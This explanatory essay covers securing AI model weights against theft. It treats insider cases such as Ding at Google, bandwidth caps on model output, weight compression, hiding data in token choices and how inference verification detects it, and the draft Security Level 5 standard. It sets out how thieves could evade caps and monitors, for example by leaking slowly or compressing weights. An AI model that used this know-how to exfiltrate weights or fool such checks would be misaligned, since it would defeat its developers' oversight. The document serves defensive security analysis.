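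Ding also knew something about Google's checks. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days to make it seem that he was at the office. This was risky, because Google's system was designed to raise an alarm when an employee's badge was scanned in one place and he logged in from another. The indictment doesn't mention any such alarm.

### Helpers and lone insiders

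Sandia treats an insider who helps outsiders as a change to the outsiders' path. The analyst removes any protection the insider could defeat and runs the calculation again. In the pump example, if an insider leaves the inner door open and its sensor off, the probability of interruption stays at 0.64, because the outer door's alarm still leaves the guards 140 seconds, which is enough. If he opens a way through the wall instead, only 104 seconds remain after that alarm, and the probability falls to 0.1. The wall therefore matters more than the inner door, even though the inner door has the better sensor.

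The instructors use worksheets to analyze an insider acting alone. The analyst sorts the staff into groups with similar access, authority and knowledge, works out each group's best method against each layer of protection, and estimates the chance of detecting it. Their example is sabotage of a reactor from its control room.

| Insider | Entering the site | Entering the control room | Sabotage in the room | Chance of detection |
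|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
| Manager | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Guard | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Technician | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Operator | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The last column combines the others the same way the pump calculation does. The operator can pass through the first two layers because he works there, so the site depends on somebody noticing what he does inside.

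Response times hardly appear. The instructors explain that guards who detect a thief inside usually catch him because he has to come out past them, so analysts often set the guards' chance of winning at 1. That is reasonable for uranium, but a thief can send a file out without leaving the building, so analysts of a computing cluster can't assume the same.

The instructors also warn against inventing "super-insiders" who have every skill and key. This advice keeps the worksheet realistic for a disgruntled technician, but at Security Level 5 a foreign intelligence service may be supplying the skills the insider lacks.

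### Putting time back

Some measures give the defender back a barrier, an alarm or a limit on how long a theft can go unnoticed.

A two-person rule requires a second qualified person to be present for a sensitive act. Sandia's version requires the two to stay in full view of each other and to know the work well enough to recognise when the other is doing something unauthorised. For files, a second engineer would approve each copy that leaves the network. If the approver questions one improper request in 100, an insider who needs 1,000 approvals will almost certainly be questioned, on average after about 100 files. If the approver questions one in 1,000, the insider has a 37 percent chance of copying every file unquestioned.

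The wait for approval counts as delay only if the approver understands what he is looking at. The time an insider spends recruiting an accomplice doesn't count either, unless the colleague reports the first approach. Colleagues may well cooperate. One of Ding's colleagues scanned his badge for him, and at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania in 1992, reactor staff and guards together stole a seven-metre fuel assembly by fixing it under a bus.

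Compartments limit each employee to the information their job requires. An insider who wants anything else has to ask for it, and the request can raise an alarm. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. Ding's lawyers replied that many of the documents were open to a wide range of staff and contractors, according to Infobae. Both could be true if the compartment was broad. Ding worked on software for graphics chips, yet the files he took included specifications for Google's own chips and its network card. Narrower compartments might have kept him from those specifications, though not from the documents he used every day.

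Limits on quantity make a large theft slow, and regular checks cap how long it can go unnoticed. If an employee can copy at most q files a day, staff check every T days, and they need R days to stop him once they know, then the most he can take is:

L = q × (T + R)

With a limit of five files a day, a check every 30 days and one day to respond, L is 155 files. Without the daily limit, the check limits only how long detection takes. An insider who knows the date of the check can take everything the following night and have about a month before the next one.

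### Small thefts and a monthly check

The formula assumes the check finds every theft. Suppose an insider wants 1,000 files and takes 100 a month for ten months. Staff check at the end of each month and stop him at once if they recognise a stolen file. How many files he gets depends on how they check.

| Monthly check | Chance of stopping him before the last month's files go | Files lost on average |
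|---|---|---|
| Account for every copied file | 100% | 100 |
| Examine one copied file in 100, at random | Over 99.9% | About 160 |
| Examine one copied file in 500, at random | 83% | About 480 |
| Investigate only people with more than 100 unexplained copies | 0 | 1,000 |

Checking weekly instead of monthly, but still examining one file in 500, would lower the average loss only from about 480 files to about 440, because staff would look at the same share of the files a little sooner. Examining a larger share would reduce the loss much more.

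An insider hopes for the outcome in the last row, and it has happened with uranium. Employees of the Chepetsk plant in Russia stole low-enriched uranium in the early 1990s by keeping within the 4 percent loss that the plant's accounts allowed. After security agents had seized 140 kilograms, a full inventory found 300 kilograms missing. The General Electric plant had a better system, which detected the two missing cans independently of the thief's extortion letter. Even so, the manager didn't know until Monday morning, about 60 hours after the theft.

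With files, staff have to account for the copies instead, which requires a record of every transfer. Google had such records, since it found Ding's uploads in them. If staff had accounted for every transfer each month, and Ding had copied a steady three or so files a day, they would have found him after roughly 90 files.

That might still have been too late for the most valuable files. The first indictment dates one of the thefts to about 1 June 2022, eleven days after the first upload. The files taken were specifications for the software that assigns work to the chips. Prosecutors call this software the "brain" of the data centres, and Ding's own company later proposed to develop software of this kind. The average number of files lost is a poor measure of the damage if the insider takes the most valuable ones first.

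### What it costs the researchers

One objection is that people who must ask before copying anything will do less research. Sandia's instructors met the same conflict in older nuclear plants, whose designers wanted open rooms and a smooth flow of material, and found that these features made insiders much harder to guard against.

The burden of an approval rule seems to depend on what the rule covers. In a rough calculation with invented figures, 500 engineers each need 20 approvals a week, and each approval takes three minutes. The approvers then spend 500 hours a week, the working time of about a dozen people, or 2.5 percent of the staff. The waiting is probably worse, because an engineer who needs an answer at ten in the evening may not get one until morning.

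The second-approver rule would disrupt far less work if it covered only copying weights out of a cluster, because engineers read design documents all day but few of them need to move a model's weights anywhere else. The administrators who run the approval system would need a second approver too, or one of them could switch it off. Sandia's instructors raise the same question about supervisors and answer that each supervisor also has a supervisor.

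According to prosecutors, at the time of the theft Google logged file transfers, identified every device on its network, required two-factor login, and limited network access for employees travelling in China. Automated tools and analysts regularly reviewed logins and badge records. Google also restricted access to sensitive files, but the prosecutors' list doesn't include a second approver for copying them or a limit on how many one engineer could copy. Prosecutors had a strong reason to make the list complete, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

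## Model weights behind a bandwidth cap

A limit on copying would have slowed Ding at Google, but the most valuable documents were small enough to get out in a day. Model weights take up terabytes, and a thief needs nearly all of them, so a limit on outgoing data can delay the theft much longer.

### A hard limit on outgoing data

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a hard limit on how fast data can leave the servers running a model. Even an attacker who controlled every server could send the weights out no faster than the limit allows. The delay is Schwartau's copying time, the size of the file divided by the bandwidth.

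The limit is practical only if customers need little data compared with the size of the weights. A language model processes text in tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word. Most of these tokens are probably input, which never has to leave the data centre. Greenblatt also argues that a developer whose best model wrote vastly more tokens than it had seen in training would do better to spend the money on training a better model. He concludes that a developer's best model might write about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), though he allows for a few orders of magnitude more. Cheaper models built for mass use write far more tokens relative to their size, so the limit protects them less well.

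His 2024 example is a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights. If it wrote a 100,000-token book for each of eight billion people, at a tenth of a bit per token, its total output would be 10 terabytes. A thief who seized every outgoing bit for the model's entire life would have a tenth of the weights. The cap makes theft over the network impossible if the model's lifetime output is smaller than its weights, but only delays theft if the output is larger.

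Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network. He gave a probability of about 60 percent to the weaker claim that compressing the output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence.

Anthropic adopted a version of this idea in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 protections* lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls limit how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, and security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks like model weights. The company expects the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone notices is very difficult, even for an attacker who has compromised much of the rest of its systems. Anthropic says that setting up the controls also forced it to find out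 what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved detection.

Anthropic did not claim to withstand a Security Level 5 attacker. The safety standard behind these measures does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights.

### Twenty-two hours or eighty-three minutes

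Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the only cable out of the cluster carries 200 megabits a second. With S for the size of the file and b for the rate at which it leaves:

S / b = (2 × 10¹² × 8 bits) / (2 × 10⁸ bits per second) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

If the defender needs four hours to detect the theft and stop it (D + R = 4 h), he has 18 hours to spare. If the thief can first shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size, 125 gigabytes, the transfer takes 83 minutes over the same cable, and the defender is more than two and a half hours too late.

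Brown and Mazeika reported in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024) that model weights can be compressed up to 16-fold with little loss, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues raised the range to between 16-fold and 100-fold.

The 16-fold result comes from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5 percent to 54.9. The compression is closer to 14-fold if the original stored each parameter in 16 bits. A model with seven billion parameters dropped from 70.5 percent to 48.5 at about 10-fold compression, and to 65.5 at about 5-fold, though the conditions of the two tests differed. The 100-fold end of the range seems to rest on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals,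 not on tests of what the compressed models can do.

A thief who wants an exact copy gains much less from compression. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports that on average up to 27 percent of the stored bits are redundant.

| Copy the thief takes | Size | Time at 200 Mbit/s | Highest cap that still gives 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file as stored | 2 TB | 22 h | 1,110 Mbit/s |
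| Exact copy, 27% smaller | 1.46 TB | 16 h | 810 Mbit/s |
| 16-fold smaller | 125 GB | 83 min | 69 Mbit/s |
| 100-fold smaller | 20 GB | 13 min | 11 Mbit/s |

An examiner can measure a cable's bandwidth, but the thief chooses S. S should be the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which nobody knows and which has fallen as methods improved. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but the compressed file grew by only 3 to 10 percent. That would lengthen an 83-minute transfer to 92 minutes at most.

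### Leaks below the cap

A thief who fills the cable leaves no room for the customers' answers. A reader's comment under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post on the subject, asked whether somebody would not notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Somebody would notice within minutes, so D is short for the fastest theft. A thief who uses a small part of the cable takes longer but is harder to see, so the examiner has to check every leak rate b up to the cap B:

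S / b > D(b) + R for every b ≤ B

D(b) is the time the defender needs to detect a leak of that size. These are the times a theft takes at different rates:

| Share of the cap | Full file, 2 TB | Shrunken file, 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 5% | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1% | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1% | 2.5 years | 58 days |

If the adversary uses 5 percent of the cap, the defender has 18.5 days to find and stop a theft of the full file. A weekly review of the logs would be fast enough if the reviewer can pick out a flow of 10 megabits a second on a line that carries up to 200.

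Measuring total traffic won't reliably detect a leak in time, because honest traffic varies. Suppose a day's total normally strays from its average by 2 percent of the cap, and that these variations are random from day to day, so the variation in the running total grows with the square root of time. If the defender raises an alarm when the excess reaches five times the normal variation, he would detect a leak of 5 percent of the cap in four days, well before the theft finishes at 18.5 days. A leak of 1 percent would take him 100 days to detect, but the theft would finish in 93.

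With these invented figures, the quickest theft that escapes detection takes about 86 days for the full file and eight hours for a file compressed 16-fold. The time falls by a factor of 256, the square of 16, because a smaller file lets the thief finish before the defender collects enough evidence. Compression therefore hurts a defender who watches traffic volumes far more than one who relies on the cap alone.

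If a model will be obsolete in a year, the defender can ignore any leak that would take longer than that to copy it. For the full file, that means any leak below about 0.25 percent of this cap. For the shrunken file, the limit is about 0.016 percent, or 32 kilobits a second, which is much too small to find in traffic totals.

### Sending less honest text

The developer can lower the cap without cutting anyone off by compressing the text it sends to customers. Greenblatt proposed an inner data centre that holds the strong model and an outer one that serves customers. Both also hold the same weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each next token, and the inner centre sends only enough data to correct the predictions. Fabien Roger tested this on small models for the post and got below one bit per token. According to the post, the tenth of a bit in the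 GPT-6 example is unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write text the weaker one predicts well.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far text can be compressed in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. The accompanying post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, converts the results into delay for a one-terabyte model whose developer sends out one terabyte of text a day. With the cap alone, the delay is about a day. The last column below adjusts the post's figures for the 16-fold compression of the weights.

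| What the developer sends | Delay, full weights | Delay, weights 16-fold smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Text compressed with a general model | 5 days | 7.5 hours |
| The same, with add-ons trained for each subject | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Answers that the model first rewrites briefly | 20 days | 30 hours |
| Ten yes-or-no answers (not yet workable) | 250 days | 16 days |

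If detection plus response (D + R) takes four hours, the bandwidth cap delays a thief who shrinks the weights long enough only if the text is compressed. Every compression method reproduces the original text exactly, except the rewritten answers and the yes-or-no method.

In the yes-or-no method, the weak model drafts an answer and asks ten questions about it, the strong model replies to each with one bit, and the weak model revises. This corrected 23 to 72 percent of the weak model's mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, counting only problems the strong model could solve. On several tests, the weak model did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, it corrected 19 percent of its mistakes this way, compared with 23 percent using the strong model's answers. Much of the gain therefore comes from the extra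 thinking rather than the ten bits.

The failures also use up most of the bandwidth. If the method worked for 40 percent of answers and the rest went out as ordinary compressed text, the average would be about 5.6 percent of the original size. That gives 18 days instead of 250.

These delays are all overestimates because the cap must leave room for traffic peaks. A cap at three times the average demand cuts each delay to a third. The post's author suggests a limiter that allows short bursts but keeps the daily total fixed. He also points out that the limit is simple enough to check, since it takes fewer than 200 lines of code or is set by the bandwidth of a wire.

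A bandwidth cap gives small files almost no protection. The post estimates that a 100-megabyte add-on to a public model could be stolen in 2.4 hours under a cap of one gigabyte a day. A signing key like the one stolen from Microsoft would take a fraction of a millisecond.

### Filtering text and checking that it is genuine

Adam Karvonen proposed in 2024 that data centres use a small language model to score how predictable each outgoing message is, and block or flag text that doesn't look like natural language. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, he calculates that if one gigabyte a day left the data centre unfiltered, 2 terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to send out, or 125 days if the weights were 16 times smaller.

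The 2,000-day figure holds only if nothing gets through the filter, and commenters objected that some data would. An attacker who controls the servers can encode data in the choice of wording. One commenter added that if text is predictable enough to pass the filter, the developer could compress it instead and lower the cap, which is easier to enforce. That seems right for an attacker who fully controls the data centre. Karvonen replied that the filter suits an attacker who holds only some of the machines, and that a developer can use both.

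A stronger test is to check whether the model wrote the text. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the server draws one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rerunning the model with the same prompt and seed should reproduce the same tokens, so a server that hides data in its answers has to replace some of the drawn tokens with others.

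*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a system in which a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server, running trusted software, reruns a random sample of the logged requests and compares the tokens, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. Checking an answer takes much less computation than generating it, because the server can process the finished answer in one pass.

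Honest servers don't reproduce their outputs exactly, because chips round numbers differently depending on what else they are running. In the paper's experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable choice at about 2 percent of tokens, and an attacker can hide data in those choices. The team calculated the most information the accepted tokens could carry. For a model with 30 billion parameters, it was under 0.5 percent of the traffic, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The abstract gives a false alarm rate below one in a hundred, while the main text gives one in ten thousand, a large difference for a service that sends billions of tokens.

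In the 2-terabyte example, a 200-fold slowdown means the full file takes 185 days to leak and the shrunken one takes 11.6 days. These times are for leaks that the checks do not catch, so D has no limit and the delay has to outlast the value of the model, not a four-hour D + R. The 11.6 days for the shrunken file is too short.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tackled the small leaks by adding up weak evidence over many answers. Their method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, however long it runs. On four models, it caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knows the seed can hide better. Against him, the results for two of the models come close to a measured D(b):

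| Model | Leak, in bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 responses | Median responses until the alarm, when there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% | 204 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0 | No alarm |

On the first model, cutting the leak rate by slightly less than half made detection take almost three times as long, so a slower thief can steal more before being detected. On the second model, honest answers already contain more of the mismatches used to detect a leak, and the leak could not be distinguished from them.

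At the post's two bytes per token, a terabyte of text a day is about 500 billion tokens. If the attacker controlled all of them, the leak of 0.030 bits per token would yield about 1.9 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the full 2 terabytes would take nearly three years and the shrunken file 66 days.

The test stopped after 250 responses, which a large service sends in well under a second, and the team set the normal level of mismatches from only 125 honest responses. A developer with far more responses for both steps might catch leaks this test missed. The guarantee against false alarms also holds only if live prompts resemble the ones used to set that level, and an attacker can choose his own prompts.

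The same experiment tested the 2025 classifier as a simple alarm that goes off at the first token it rates dangerous. It went off on at least 98 percent of honest streams and missed every attacker who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues left the rule for combining tokens to the operator, so this is evidence against the crudest use of their classifier, not against their limit on the leak.

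Both methods need a verification server that the attacker has not reached, logs he cannot alter and a random sample he cannot predict. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no side channel, such as message timing. They suggest keeping the verification server almost entirely offline, which is feasible because it does not have to answer customers quickly.

### When the output outgrows the weights

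Greenblatt's strongest case, in which a model's lifetime output is smaller than its weights, does not fit the newer estimates. The post's figures for OpenAI are a terabyte of text a day and a model of about a terabyte, so the output passes the size of the weights on the second day. Six months of output would be 180 times the size of the model. One commenter estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day, and weights in the same range. Only the developers know the real numbers, but if these outsiders' guesses are roughly right, the cap can only delay theft of the weights.

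Pictures and sound make it much worse. Brown and colleagues modelled a theft of 3.6 terabytes of weights by an attacker who receives the output of 200,000 user accounts and can use a tenth of it. Their formula and figures give these times:

| What each user receives in a day | Data per user | Full weights | Weights 32-fold smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
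| Also one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

They assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day. Stealing the full weights in the first row would then almost certainly fail, while stealing the shrunken weights would succeed 83 percent of the time. They acknowledge that the chance of detection should rise with the attacker's activity, as D(b) allows, so the fast thefts in the lower rows are probably riskier than in their model.

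Their remedy is to cap only the servers that hold the language model. Those servers would send text to other machines, which would produce the images, voice and video outside the cap. This works if a separate model makes the media. If the protected model produces the video itself, the developer has to let the video through the cap.

### Partial copies, several exits and a drive in a pocket

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so stopping a theft after 90 percent of the file has been copied counts as a success. But the thief keeps what he has copied. If he breaks in again a month later, he needs only the last tenth, and the cap delays him by a little over two hours instead of 22. An examiner therefore has to count everything that may have leaked since the developer finished the model, not just since the latest alarm.

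Greenblatt suggests shuffling the order of the weights at intervals so that pieces taken on different days don't fit together. The shuffling doesn't change the model's behaviour. When Brown and colleagues tested such a defence, they recovered a single layer easily but had much more trouble with a whole model. They prefer a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the copy was made. The mark adds no delay, but it can show the owner of a stolen model which data centre to investigate.

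The calculation also assumes that the weights can leave from only one place. If ten data centres hold the weights and each has its own cap of 200 megabits a second, a thief inside all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 2.2 hours. If 10,000 servers each had that cap, the theft would take eight seconds. The cap has to cover every place that holds the weights, including backups, researchers' machines and other companies' clouds. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls. Its examples, which are not a complete list, include two-person code review, audit logs and penetration tests but not bandwidth limits. The draft Security Level 5 standard has its own rule on caps.

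Researchers are a harder case than customers because they move more data. Greenblatt would put them in an intermediate zone beside the inner data centre, with one bandwidth cap between the two and another between the zone and the outside world. Much of their work could stay in the building, as could the model's discarded drafts and intermediate reasoning.

A bandwidth cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Two terabytes fit on a thumb-sized device, and copying them at one gigabyte a second takes 33 minutes. Greenblatt proposes a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, from which nothing leaves except people. Guards would search and scan them on the way out, and staff would work in groups of five whose members watch one another. He concedes that a storage device without metal might get past the guards, and that someone could drill through a wall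 or hide a small robot in the building during construction.

An attacker who controls the servers may not need to steal the weights. He can run the model there without the developer's monitoring and send out only its answers, which pass through the cap because they look like answers to customers. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less harmful than theft, since it ends when the defender regains control. But the cap doesn't delay this kind of misuse, so the exposure lasts for the full detection and response time, D + R.

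## The draft Security Level 5 standard

To set a bandwidth cap, the owner of model weights has to know who might try to steal the weights and how long the thieves could keep trying. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, is writing a standard for the highest level.

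### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | No number given |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and the owner's own staff | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
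| SL5 | The most capable states on the handful of operations they rank highest | 8 |

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method is for each group of attackers. A score describes how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The scores don't measure how long an attack takes.

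RAND's overviews of the five levels set no times for the attacker or the defender. The SL4 overview comes closest, with hardware-enforced limits on output rate and a "time-buffered review", but it gives no figure for either. The experts disagreed heatedly about the output limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very harmful to it. Both may be right about different companies, since a public chatbot may send out far more text than a model used only by its owner's researchers.

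Experts disagreed even more about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Inside the draft

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's standard in March 2026. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The group updated the web edition on 4 June but kept the version number and the wording of the bandwidth rule, *Prevent Exfiltration*.

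The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. It may link several sites through encrypted lines, each with two encryption devices from different makers. The network contains "weight enclaves", separate zones for the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave has to fit inside one building and run only code that the owner has tested and signed. Researchers can't write and try out code there. Models may run their own experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

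All of this equipment is in rooms built to an applicable part of the rules for SCIFs. Entrances have two interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Only people with the highest of five company-run clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

### Which requirements are times

| Requirement | Time or rate in the draft | What an examiner could measure |
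|---|---|---|
| Guards respond to an alarm | 5 or 15 minutes | Arrival time in unannounced drills |
| The company screens its staff again | Every 18 months at the lowest clearance, every 13 at the highest | How often the check finds a staged problem |
| A cap limits data leaving an enclave | A rate, with no figure | Bits per second |
| Testers try to get data out | Repeated tests, with no interval | Time until staff notice |
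| Chips respond to tampering | None | Time from opening a chip to erasing its secrets |
| Interlocking doors | None | Time needed to force them |
| Two people approve sensitive acts | None | Time to get both approvals, and the share of bad requests they refuse |
| Shielded racks | None, but a 100-decibel cut in signals | Rate at which data could leak by radio |
| Only signed code runs | None | No time |
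| Two makers supply the encryption devices | None | No time |
| The network has no outside connection | None | No time |

The guards' arrival time is the only figure that can be used directly to compare delay with detection plus response. A running cluster holds its weights in the memory of working machines, so it seems closer to open storage, which has the five-minute limit.

Rescreening staff is a slow form of detection. If a spy service recruits an employee with the highest clearance at a random moment, the employee's next routine check is six and a half months away on average, and it may not reveal anything.

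The last three requirements determine whether an attack is possible. A chip that accepts only signed code stops a thief indefinitely if he has no signing key, and does not delay him if he has one. Crediting this rule with a two-hour delay, for example, would be wrong in both cases. The probability that the rule stops the thief would be a better measure, but someone would have to estimate it.

The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The ratings at Y-12 before the break-in are a reason to doubt that it does.

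### A cap that works without an alarm

The draft requires a hardware limit on the rate at which data leaves each enclave, low enough to make theft of the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales". It specifies neither the rate nor the time scale. The following table relates the two for a 2-terabyte file and for a copy compressed 16-fold.

| What the cap has to outlast | Highest cap, full file | Highest cap, compressed copy |
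|---|---|---|
| Four hours of detection and response | 1,110 Mbit/s | 69 Mbit/s |
| One year | 507 kbit/s | 32 kbit/s |
| Three years | 169 kbit/s | 11 kbit/s |

An owner who trusts staff to stop a theft within four hours can allow about 2,200 times as much traffic as one who assumes nobody will notice for a year. The one-year cap of 32 kilobits a second carries 2,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, which is enough for 40 AI research agents if each writes 50 tokens a second. The four-hour cap would be enough for about 87,000.

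Thiergart and colleagues take the cautious position that the cap should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Schwartau advises the opposite, relying on fast detection and response.

Detection takes little bandwidth from the researchers, and staff can test it with staged thefts. It can also reveal an exit that the owner forgot to cap.

But Schwartau's test needs an upper limit on detection time, and the attackers at this level make that very hard to give. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent hacking groups remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. If detection might take three years, a four-hour estimate is worthless. With a cap, the owner can leave detection out of the inequality:

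S / b > V

S is the size of the smallest useful copy, b is the cap and V is the time until the model is no longer worth stealing.

The draft's cap on output seems right for protecting weights, as long as researchers can work within it. Thiergart and colleagues say the model must be much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and that otherwise the owner needs other controls. This condition is more plausible for the case they mainly have in mind, a laboratory whose models do its own AI research, than for a public chatbot. To reduce output, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. They also require monitoring, so the cap limits the loss if the monitoring fails.

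The draft has an exception that the table above leaves out. Transfers too large for the cap must travel on encrypted drives, so an authorised courier can carry in an afternoon what the cap would spread over a year. This is the fastest way to move data out, and an examiner who certified only the cap would miss it. Encryption and approval by two people protect this route.

The cap also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because enclaves are not allowed to connect directly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange their results once a day by courier, but say that such training might not be feasible.

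### Armed seizure

RAND's list of attacks includes an armed break-in. In a break-in, the guards have five minutes to arrive, and the attackers have to reach usable weights before then. In the draft's design, the weights arrive at each AI chip encrypted and only the chip decrypts them, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. The attackers must either read the weights inside a chip or obtain the keys.

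The thieves don't have to do this in the building. If they load the machines into a truck and leave within four minutes, they can work on the chips for months in their own laboratory, where no guards will interrupt them. The five minutes are their deadline for getting away, and after that only the chips' own protection delays them.

The draft therefore requires chips that detect tampering, and their response "may include zeroization", which means erasing the sensitive data. It doesn't specify how quickly. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, so a circuit can overwrite it in far less than a second. Automatic erasure would cut the response from minutes to less than a second, and the guards would no longer have to win a fight to keep the weights secret. An operator at another site could also erase the keys remotely. The one minute in the table for the operator's decision is an assumption.

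| Response | Time after the alarm | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Guards arrive | Up to 5 minutes, then a fight | The attackers block the road or win |
| A remote operator erases the keys | Perhaps a minute to decide | He hesitates, or the attackers cut the line |
| The chip erases its own keys | Probably under a second | The attackers get past its sensor |

The operator's line is easy to protect in principle, because the machines could erase their keys whenever they lose contact. The chip's sensor also has to work in the truck, where there is no mains power, so either it needs a battery or the chip has to lose its keys as soon as the power fails.

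Erasing the keys in the chips doesn't help if the attackers can get other keys. Two authorised people must always be present, but an armed team could threaten both. The draft mentions splitting secrets cryptographically, so that no one person holds a whole key. If one part is always in another building, the attackers can't get the key by capturing a single site.

False alarms also cause problems for automatic erasure. If each of a cluster's 10,000 chips wrongly detected tampering once in ten years, about three chips a day would lose their keys, and staff could reload them. But if a fence alarm erased every key in the building, the cluster would never run at a site with the false alarm rate that Zak described for Y-12, more than 1,000 a day. The owner therefore has to put the automatic trigger on the chip, where false alarms are rare and easy to fix, and have a person decide whether to erase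 the keys when the building's alarm goes off.

RAND's five levels concern only theft of the weights. The draft also aims to protect the system's integrity and availability, and key erasure works against availability. A saboteur who wants to stop the research could deliberately trigger it. One with explosives needs only to reach the machines, so the five-minute response time is again the figure that matters.

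### Years before the clock starts

The attacker considered in the draft standard is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation also has state infrastructure and access that its agency has built up over decades.

Almost none of that effort counts as delay, because it takes place before any alarm. RAND adds that the price of a single attack is misleading for the same reason. A way to break into a common web browser might cost an estimated $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

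An adversary can begin preparing an attack long before the target exists. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can add a way around every other protection. They require the owner to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. If ten chips out of 10,000 have been altered, a random sample of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including one. Even then, the test may not reveal the alteration, because the owner checks that the security features work, and they would still work on a chip with a secret way around them.

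An adversary can also put people in place early. RAND describes states that train agents to be strong job candidates and can use agents they trained years before choosing a target. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a private company's vetting is limited and ask whether the government would have to help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering personnel as well as hardware, software and buildings.

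In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force sets a target for AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It predicts that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. An attacker who has been preparing for three years would already be inside the company when it made the decision. Closing the outside connections would cut off the attacker's remote access, but altered chips and recruited employees would move into the new network with everything else.

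The defender's best chance during this period is to notice the attacker's preparation. Suppose the attacker has to prepare a separate way through each independent layer, and the defender has a 10 percent chance of noticing each attempt. The chance of noticing at least one is 19 percent with SL3's two layers, 34 percent with four, and 57 percent with SL5's eight. These figures are probably too high, because the attacker can buy the same equipment and practise at home. They also assume that the defender understands what he has noticed.

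After successful preparation, little in the draft still delays the attacker. He has the credentials, knows the flaws and has an accomplice in the room. The cap still slows him unless he altered the limiter or added another exit during the years of preparation. An examiner could reasonably concentrate on these few physical parts and inspect them repeatedly.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

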